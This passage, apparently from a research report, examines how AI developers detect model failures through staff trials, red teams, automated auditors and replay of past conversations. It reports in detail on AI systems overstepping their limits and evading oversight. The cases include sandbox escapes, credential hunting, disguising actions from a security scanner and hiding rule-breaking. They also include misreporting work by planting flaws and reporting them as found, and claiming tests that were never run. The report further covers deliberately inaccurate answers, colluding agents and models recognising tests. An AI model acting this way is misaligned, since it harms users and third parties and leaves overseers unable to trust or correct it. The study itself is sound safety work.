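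A day of staff use is unlikely to reveal rare failures. As a rough calculation, if 100 people each sent 40 messages during the check, a type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages would have a 33% chance of appearing among the 4,000 sent. One that occurs once in 500,000 would have a chance of less than 1%. The automated assessments added far more than 4,000 transcripts, but few resembled the long sessions in which the trouble later occurred.

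### What happened once staff had the model

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its assessment of the model. In it, the company reported a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted an employee's internal technical material on a public website. Early versions also searched for login credentials and sometimes obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

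In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Once it found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it had been told not to use, and it reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity in such episodes found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even when its written reasoning was ambiguous. An employee reading the same session would have seen only the written text.

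The most dramatic incident on Anthropic's list came from a behavioural test, not from staff use. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and to message the researcher if it succeeded. The model escaped and sent the message. It then published details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic had some warning of this kind of behaviour from training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would make its task easier, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Before giving staff the model, the company was somewhat concerned by similar shortcuts but could not tell how they would carry over to real work. It says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

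Even those early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the model staff had used before. Mythos Preview still caused more serious incidents, because it was more capable and because staff gave it wider access and checked on it less often as they came to find it reliable. Harm can therefore rise while the failure rate falls, and a trial that only counts failures would not detect this.

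### What staff reported and what the scans found

Anthropic collected casual feedback and separately ran automated scans of completed internal sessions. The most common complaint about the final version was that it was too persistent and kept trying to finish a task despite obstacles that should have made it stop and wait for a person. Anthropic considers this a milder and more common form of the recklessness behind the serious incidents.

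Staff also noticed problems that a search for misconduct would probably have missed. Early versions wrote technical prose so dense that even specialists struggled to follow it, and sometimes refused reasonable research requests. They also referred to instructions or data that did not exist. Some employees reported improvements, such as the model checking the work of agents it was directing instead of accepting their wrong conclusions.

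The scans found rarer behaviour, and Anthropic gave an upper limit for how often each kind occurred. The table applies those limits to 1.2 million completions, the size of the hypothetical trial if each use were one completion. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that developers would hear about 5% of failures without scans.

| Behaviour found by the scans | Share of completions | Expected number in 1.2 million | Chance of at least one staff report |
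|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | under 0.01% | up to 120 | up to 99.8% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% | up to 120 | up to 99.8% |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | up to 2.4 | up to 11% |
| Sharing confidential data through outside services | under 0.0002% | up to 2.4 | up to 11% |

At the higher rates, the developers would probably learn of the problem even if staff reported only one failure in 20. At the lower rates, a trial of this size would contain only a couple of failures, and the developers would most likely hear of none. The dishonesty included adding security flaws to software under analysis and then reporting them as if they had already been there. A user who had asked for a search for flaws would have had little reason to be suspicious when some were reported.

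These rates are per completion (one stretch of model output), and an agent may produce dozens of completions in a single task. If a task takes 50 completions, a failure that occurs once in 500,000 completions could affect up to 1 in 10,000 tasks. The rates also exclude any failures the scans missed. The model had already shown it was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor, and Anthropic had tested only one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

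The rate of concealment gives a rough idea of the trial's size. The scans found clear cases of the model covering its tracks in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Since there was more than one such case, the scans must have covered over two million transcripts, each of which can contain many uses. The trial was therefore considerably larger than the hypothetical one, as it had to be to find cases this rare.

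The scans found no clear case of concealment in the final version. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need three million clean transcripts from that version to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a million. If the final version had produced only a million transcripts and had not improved, the scans would still have had at least a 37% chance of finding no cases. Anthropic's belief that the final version is much better is also based on targeted tests and on changes it made to the training.

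Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. A pilot with outside organisations produced no reports of serious incidents, but it was too small to provide much evidence about rare ones. Since the public never used the model, nobody can compare the failures staff found with those the public would have found, so nobody can measure the yield of the best-documented staff trial.

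### Successes that shrank on inspection

Staff can also be wrong about what a model does well. In the first weeks, employees made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each one and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. In others, Anthropic reconstructed the sequence of events and it was no longer clear who deserved the credit. The company acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up the positive claims.

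Anthropic surveyed 18 of its employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the employees, as had happened with the previous model.

Some of the model's failures could easily be mistaken for successes. One employee asked it to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. Someone who saw only the best time would have thought the work had succeeded. Another employee knew enough about computer chips to find four separate errors in a tutorial the model had written about them, and kept finding errors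 after twice asking it to check its facts.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI withdrew a general-purpose model from its staff after limited, monitored internal use revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

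One failure occurred while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions after spending an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up on that step. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no failure, so the length of each task matters as well as the number of tasks.

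In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, though it told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. The problem was visible only in the whole sequence of actions, but OpenAI's safeguards judged each action separately, and none looked especially alarming on its own.

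OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations, and found that a model which did better on them also behaved better in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then restored access for a limited number of staff.

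OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A similar command could do a lot of harm if it didn't time out, though OpenAI may have good reasons for its rating.

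By July 20, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards. It did not publish how many employees or tasks were involved. If staff had given the model 1,000 long tasks in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 333 tasks by the rule of three, which is not very reassuring for a model that can work for days. Still, when the company turns failures into new evaluations, it can run them on every later model.

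### Later Claude models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 again combines casual staff reports with automated scans. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. It did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on tests of behaviour, but better than most earlier Claude models. Finding a problem in one model and training against it evidently did not guarantee that the next model would behave better.

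The same card lists five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In four of them, the model misrepresented its work or claimed more than it had checked. It described a production release as healthy without enough checking, said it had tested something end to end when it had not, and reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. It also tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview had already found that the model tended to make up steps it claimed to have completed, so recognising this type of failure had not been enough to eliminate it.

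The problem of models searching for credentials lasted at least as long. It appeared in early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later traced credential guessing in Fable 5.1 and its other production models to flawed training tasks. Developers can learn from staff use that a behaviour exists, but they may need to investigate the training separately to find its cause.

Evaluations found other problems with Mythos 5 in areas where staff trials do little testing. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of its handling of child safety needed improvement. The company addressed most of these problems by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app.

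### How long it took to discover some incidents

A log is useful only when someone searches it, which can happen very late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies.

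According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing, and on July 18 the model submitted a made-up sighting to a police tip line. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

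Anthropic's instructions for that test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Whoever wrote them had tried to list everything the model should not do, but had not anticipated this failure. The test was automated, and an employee watching the session would probably have recognised the problem at once.

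An earlier incident went unnoticed for longer, about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, from January, in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

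Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A quick first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. The incidents happened during evaluations, so the delays don't measure how quickly a company notices failures in staff use. But staff trials now rely on logs and scans too, and a two-week trial would end long before anyone noticed a failure that takes seven months to find.

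### The risk of letting staff use an untested model

METR and another testing organisation, Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that internal use is itself a risk and that companies should assess it before it begins. An internal model may have access to the company's source code, computers and unreleased research, and outsiders may not know it exists. METR also warned that someone could steal or misuse a dangerous model before any public release. Apollo was particularly worried about companies using internal models to speed up AI research, because a model with the wrong goals could then influence its successors.

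Later events give this argument some support. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Mythos Preview, the model damaged colleagues' work and exposed internal material. A company also can't reliably take back what its model has published. OpenAI quickly closed its model's contest submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it in their own record-setting entries. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the original.

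The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the introduction of the 24-hour review an important and overlooked detail. Reviewing a model before staff use it directly addresses part of what Apollo and METR asked for. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests in the software that agents use.

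The developers reply that they need limited, monitored use to find such failures. OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, and that starting with limited access let it pause and repair the model before more people had it. Anthropic likewise found it hard to reproduce long working sessions outside real use. Both companies found failures in staff use that their evaluations had missed, which supports their reply. But it justifies internal use only to the extent that the use is limited and someone is watching closely enough to stop it.

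A company can estimate how closely it needs to monitor a trial. If each serious incident has a chance $d$ of reaching someone who can stop the trial, and incidents are independent, the expected number of incidents up to and including the first one detected is $1/d$. That is 20 incidents if $d$ is 5%, and fewer than two if monitoring catches 60%. Any delay adds to the total. If the model causes one serious incident a day and people take two months to learn of the first detected one, about 60 more will have happened by then. Restricting access reduces the number of incidents per day, but it doesn't change $1/d$.

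Finding problems quickly therefore matters as much as finding them thoroughly. The scans of Mythos Preview's sessions ran after any damage had already been done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer system that checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A system like this can catch harmful behaviour before it does damage, at least if its designers anticipated that kind of behaviour.

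A company could also let thousands of employees chat with a new model from the first day, which would provide variety at little risk to internal systems, and give the model the ability to act on company computers in stages. But chat alone would have revealed few of the incidents described here, because most of them required a model with real access and, in OpenAI's case, an hour for repeated attempts.

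## What specialist red teams find that staff do not

Hardly anyone at an AI company asks for help with a nerve agent during ordinary work, so a staff trial shows almost nothing about how the model would answer such a request. Companies rely on specialist red teaming to find failures like this.

The testers start from a list of harms. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from harmful manipulation and from loss of control over the model. Some tests are much narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model is given a broken search tool to check whether it deceives the user, and another in which hard security problems contain a trap.

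The testers also need to know the subject, because an ordinary employee, unlike a virologist, couldn't tell whether an answer about growing a virus would work. When the model refuses a request, a tester keeps trying other approaches, whereas an employee would usually give up and get on with the job. Finally, someone judges how severe each failure is, which depends partly on how much the model could help a person who meant harm.

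### Why a few hundred attempts can be enough

The earlier formula for the failure rate weights each prompt's chance of a bad answer, $p_B(x)$, by how often people send that prompt. A red team leaves the model's chances as they are and replaces the public's mix of prompts with its own, $t(x)$. The failure rate within the test is then

$$r_{\text{test}}=\sum_x t(x)\,p_B(x),$$

and the chance of at least one failure in $m$ independent attempts is about $1-e^{-m\,r_{\text{test}}}$.

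Suppose one public message in 100,000 asks for help with a particular crime, and the model gives that help one time in 50. This failure would then occur about once in 5 million messages. Even if employees asked about the crime as often as the public does, the hypothetical trial of 1.2 million messages would have only a 21% chance of containing such a failure. A tester who sends only these requests has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure within 300 attempts. Ordinary use would need about 30 million messages to reach the same chance.

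The drawback is that a developer can tell very little from the result about how often the failure happens in public. The tester would expect six failures in 300 attempts whether these requests made up one public message in 1,000 or one in 10 million. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, the first would mean 50,000 failures a day and the second five. A developer could correct for this by weighting each kind of request by how often the public sends it, but would need to know those frequencies, and testers often write requests that hardly anyone else would send.

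### What the testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models from several companies. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. AISI had access to non-public tools and design details, so it could test more thoroughly than it could have with public materials alone.

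Some of AISI's tests measure what a model can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a practice company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result shows how much harm could follow if those safeguards failed, rather than a failure of the released product. Staff would never have discovered this by using the model for ordinary office work.

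METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Employees easily overlook such cheating.

Companies also run such tests themselves. OpenAI keeps a set of jailbreaks (inputs written to get round a model's refusals) for requests about hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check whether old weaknesses have returned, as they sometimes do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance slip in GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the models refuse. A staff trial would probably not have shown the change, because it has no fixed set of attacks to repeat.

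The published results rarely include the number of hours the testers spent, which makes it hard to compare teams.

### Using one model to test another

Automated auditors do a growing share of this work. A developer tells one model what to look for, and that model poses as a user and sends messages to the candidate model. It can also simulate the results when the candidate tries to run a program or open a file. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it. A company can run thousands of these conversations overnight, including ones that people would find unpleasant to conduct.

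The AuditBench experiments showed that an auditor's skill varies a great deal with the type of failure. Auditors also struggle to imitate very long working sessions. The scoring model makes mistakes too. AISI uses one to count cheating in its security tests, and checked it against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the scorer may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in programming tasks and using software that can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This is fault seeding again, but with the fault planted in the task for the model to find.

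A developer can also check an automated test by running it on a model that should fail. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it through simulated security incidents. The model broke out of its restrictions and attacked outside systems, all within the simulation. Several public Claude models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment was meant to study the effects of flawed training, but it also shows that the simulations can detect at least one badly behaved model.

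### Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, which ran the two agent competitions described earlier, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

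GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, scoring 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If Gray Swan added 25 scenarios in which no model cheated, every score would halve.

The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often people will encounter cheating. In Anthropic's internal traffic, monitors found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about 400 times less often than Fable 5.2 cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. The two figures cover different models and behaviours, but a large gap is unsurprising when testers choose situations where cheating is advantageous.

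The tracker is better used to compare models, since they all face the same scenarios. Even then, the 95% range for a single model can be wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, according to Faisal), and the ranking depends on the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

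In the tracker's chemical-weapons test, a single attempt to attack GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success. A determined person would try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 76%. The true figure would be lower if a few requests account for most of the successes, and higher if attackers learn from their failures.

### Models that recognise a test

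All these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evidence from the model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test suite. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model probably recognises some kinds of test more often than others. A request for a nerve agent looks more like a test than a request for a recipe, so a model may recognise nearly all the tests for the most serious harms, and a clean result on those would then mean very little. If a model instead recognised a random 29% of tests and behaved perfectly on those, 300 clean attempts would count as 213, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. Recognising a test may also not change what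 a model does, and the 29% figure doesn't measure how often it did. Models recognise tests less often when developers test them by replaying real conversations.

### Break-ins that went unread

In the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. The incidents also show that a test can produce a serious failure without anyone finding out.

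In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One outside partner built all the tests. A mistake left them connected to the internet, and the instructions didn't tell the model which systems it was allowed to attack. The four incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. According to Anthropic, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

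Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably scanners run by security companies. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Anthropic had records of the incidents but had not read them. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations had run, and it began the search that found the first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A review of a random 10% of transcripts would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs.

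Anthropic took longer still to understand the transcripts. On July 30, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's run, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

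Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed anything this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, running the test twice before release would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still behaved this way about 30% of the time, though always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

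The OpenAI incident involved many more agents. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of security problems, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation took three people six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators made their last visit partly to examine a more complete set of transcripts. Reading the results of a test can cost far more than a company expects when it plans the test.

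Outside testers have had incidents too. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online during an AISI evaluation. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved. It also asks them to tell the model what it must not touch and to monitor every run live.

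### Compared with a staff trial

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts, 300 on each of ten listed harms, including the crime from the earlier example. The staff trial is the usual one of 1.2 million messages, in which 5% of failures reach the developers.

| Failure type | Chance that staff report it | Chance that it occurs in the red team's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources, in 1 of 1,000 uses of any kind | over 99.99% | 95% |
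| Help with the crime, in 1 of 50 requests for it | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| The payroll failure, which affects 1 user in 100,000 | 2.6% | close to zero |

Staff would send about 60 reports of invented sources while doing work they had to do anyway, so most of the extra effort would go into reading the reports. The red team would expect to see three such cases, and a tester concentrating on weapons might not write them down.

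For the crime, by contrast, expert testing is cheaper than a staff trial at any plausible rate of pay. An expert who makes ten attempts an hour would need about five hours to find one failure. Staff testing would need 100 million messages for one expected report, which is about 83 trials of this size.

If none of the testers' 300 requests for help with the crime succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate for such requests is 1%. Such requests make up one public message in 100,000, so the bound on the rate of these failures across all public messages is 1 in 10 million, if the testers' requests are at least as likely to succeed as the public's. That is 25 times lower than the bound from a staff trial with no failures and perfect reporting, but it covers only this one crime. The staff trial's bound covers every kind of failure that could arise in the employees' work.

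Neither method is likely to reveal the payroll failure, because hardly any employees convert payroll software and no tester would think to put it on a list. People who do this work may already have sent earlier models the prompts that would expose the failure.

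## Replaying past conversations on a model before release

In replay testing, a company with an older model in public use gives past conversations to a candidate model to see how it would have answered. The company doesn't have to estimate how common each kind of use is, because a random sample of public messages contains each kind in roughly its real proportion. If 2% of public messages are about relationships, a sample of 200,000 includes about 4,000 of them, compared with 600 in the hypothetical staff trial of 1.2 million messages.

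OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. The company announced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and its researchers published the details in July in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

The developer first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it, including the old answer. If someone planning a holiday asked about ferries in their fourth message, the candidate model receives the first three exchanges and the ferry question, then writes its own answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any important ones. For each behaviour on the list, a grader (a language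 model with fixed instructions) marks the answers that show it. The share of answers marked is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. All came from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out employees, business customers, programming agents and any conversation with a file attached. Someone converting payroll records would probably attach a file, so even this sample might miss the payroll failure.

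The researchers made their forecasts by replaying about 200,000 conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

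The researchers registered forecasts for 20 behaviours on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives seven of the 20, as rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
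| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (described below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is impressive. The worst miss is in the last row, where the replay predicted that the problem would shrink by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

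OpenAI reports that its forecasts across three releases were off by a median factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number is 10. It put the worst errors at roughly a factor of 10, though the calculator-hacking forecast in the later paper was off by a factor of 21.

The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For prohibited content alone, it was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of past prompts chosen because they had made models misbehave, was right in 7 of those 13.

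Williams and colleagues also tried the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The replay was no more accurate overall. By the published rates, both had a median error of about 1.5 times for GPT-5.4, and the worst error from assuming no change was under 6 times. The replay was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But that comparison favours the replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times on those behaviours, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones they will be. The replay is more useful for warning that a behaviour is about to become more common than for measuring how often it will happen.

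The search for unlisted behaviour has had one real test. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers say their audit would have found this before release, even though the old conversations came from a model that did not do it. However, this is weak evidence about rarer failures, because they ran the audit after release, when they already knew what to look for, and because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

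A similar audit of the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new failure type. The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times, and calculated that a type occurring once in 35,000 answers would almost certainly appear that often. By the same rule, an audit of 200,000 replayed conversations would reliably find only types that occur about once in 10,000 answers or more often. A replay can therefore measure a known failure at much lower rates than it can reliably discover a new one.

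### Imperfect simulation and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different prompts. Write $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ for the failure rate when the new model answers the old model's conversations, $r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ for the rate when it answers its own conversations again in the simulation, and $r(\text{new})$ for its rate in real use. The error in the forecast is then

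$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})}=\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of changed prompts, because the model and the simulation stay the same. The second is the effect of the simulation, because the model and the prompts stay the same. These effects can cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

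For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected.

Changed prompts may be harder to deal with. Rates of misbehaviour drifted while a single model was in use, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of the drift may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. Still, the researchers now think they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole period.

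By July, OpenAI was using replay routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The company now also replays conversations on the old model and compares the two simulations, so an error that halved both models' rates would not change the ratio between them. This method predicted a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. OpenAI could not check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much, so few forecasts have yet been publicly compared with outcomes.

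Replay has a clear advantage with models that recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluations from a mix of transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests that way, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. A single task can involve hundreds of commands, and each result depends on the state of the files and systems at the time. A developer can't let the candidate model run commands on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

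OpenAI's solution is to have another model make up the tools' results. Researchers tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 doing the work and GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To check its realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. But GPT-5.4 was judging its own simulations and may have missed mistakes in them. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged simulations for later models, it chose the simulated session about 42% of the time.

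The replay predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real staff use found a rise of similar size. This is encouraging, but the replay depended partly on a staff trial, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview also used a week of coding requests from staff.

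OpenAI later replayed 54,218 staff tasks on GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it flagged searches for credentials more often. Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which other models had produced. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Some of the drop could also be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because it relies on the model's written reasoning and Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating thoughts.

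### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside a company can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT's models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations on each of three models. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat replay also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

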